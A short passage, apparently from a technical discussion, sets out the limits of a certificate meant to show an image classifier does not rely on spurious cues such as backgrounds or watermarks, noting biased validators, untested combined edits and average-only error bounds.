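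The proof assumes that the valid edits the validator accepts are a fair sample of ordinary inputs. Suppose a validator accepts only edits of pictures that the model already gets wrong, and the edits never change the model's answer. The model is then wrong about every accepted edit, but the certificate shows little more than the model's ordinary error rate. A validator that tends to reject the edits most likely to change the model's answer also makes the model look safer than it is.

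The certificate doesn't cover shortcuts that none of the edits change, so a model could pass when the backgrounds are changed and still rely on the watermark. It covers mixtures of pictures with one edit each, but not pictures with two edits at once. In those, two shortcuts could together outweigh the core clue even if neither could alone. The certificate also covers only the average error over the edited pictures, so the error could be higher in the group where every background suggests the wrong bird.
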